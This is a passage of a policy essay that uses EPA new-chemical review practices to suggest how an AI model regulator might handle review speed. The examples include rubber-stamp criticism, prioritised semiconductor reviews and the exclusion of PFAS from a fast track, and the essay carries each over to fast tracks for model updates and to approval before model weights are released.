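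An overloaded regulator can also clear products too quickly. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews* reports that environmental groups accused the first Trump administration of pushing staff so hard that reviews became rubber stamps. An EPA official said the agency's recent, faster reviews protect health and the environment. The high clearance rate in 2019 fits the critics' account but doesn't prove it, since EPA may have been right to clear those chemicals. If a regulator clears an AI model after a hasty review, customers may trust the model more than an unreviewed one.

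Better organization can reduce the need for staff. Freedhoff said that EPA reviewed semiconductor chemicals in about a third of the usual time by giving them priority and standardizing the assessments. An AI regulator could similarly reuse its findings when a new model has the same safeguards as an earlier one, and spend its time on what has changed. This would help least with new capabilities, where an objection may matter most, because there would be no earlier findings to reuse.

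Fast tracks also need limits. The EPA has a shorter review for chemicals made in small quantities, and Senator Jeff Merkley's staff counted about 600 PFAS, a family of very persistent chemicals, that had come through it. The Biden administration later made PFAS ineligible because they were too complicated for a short review. An equivalent rule for AI would let a minor update to a hosted model proceed if reviewers said nothing, but would always require explicit approval to publish a new model's weights.
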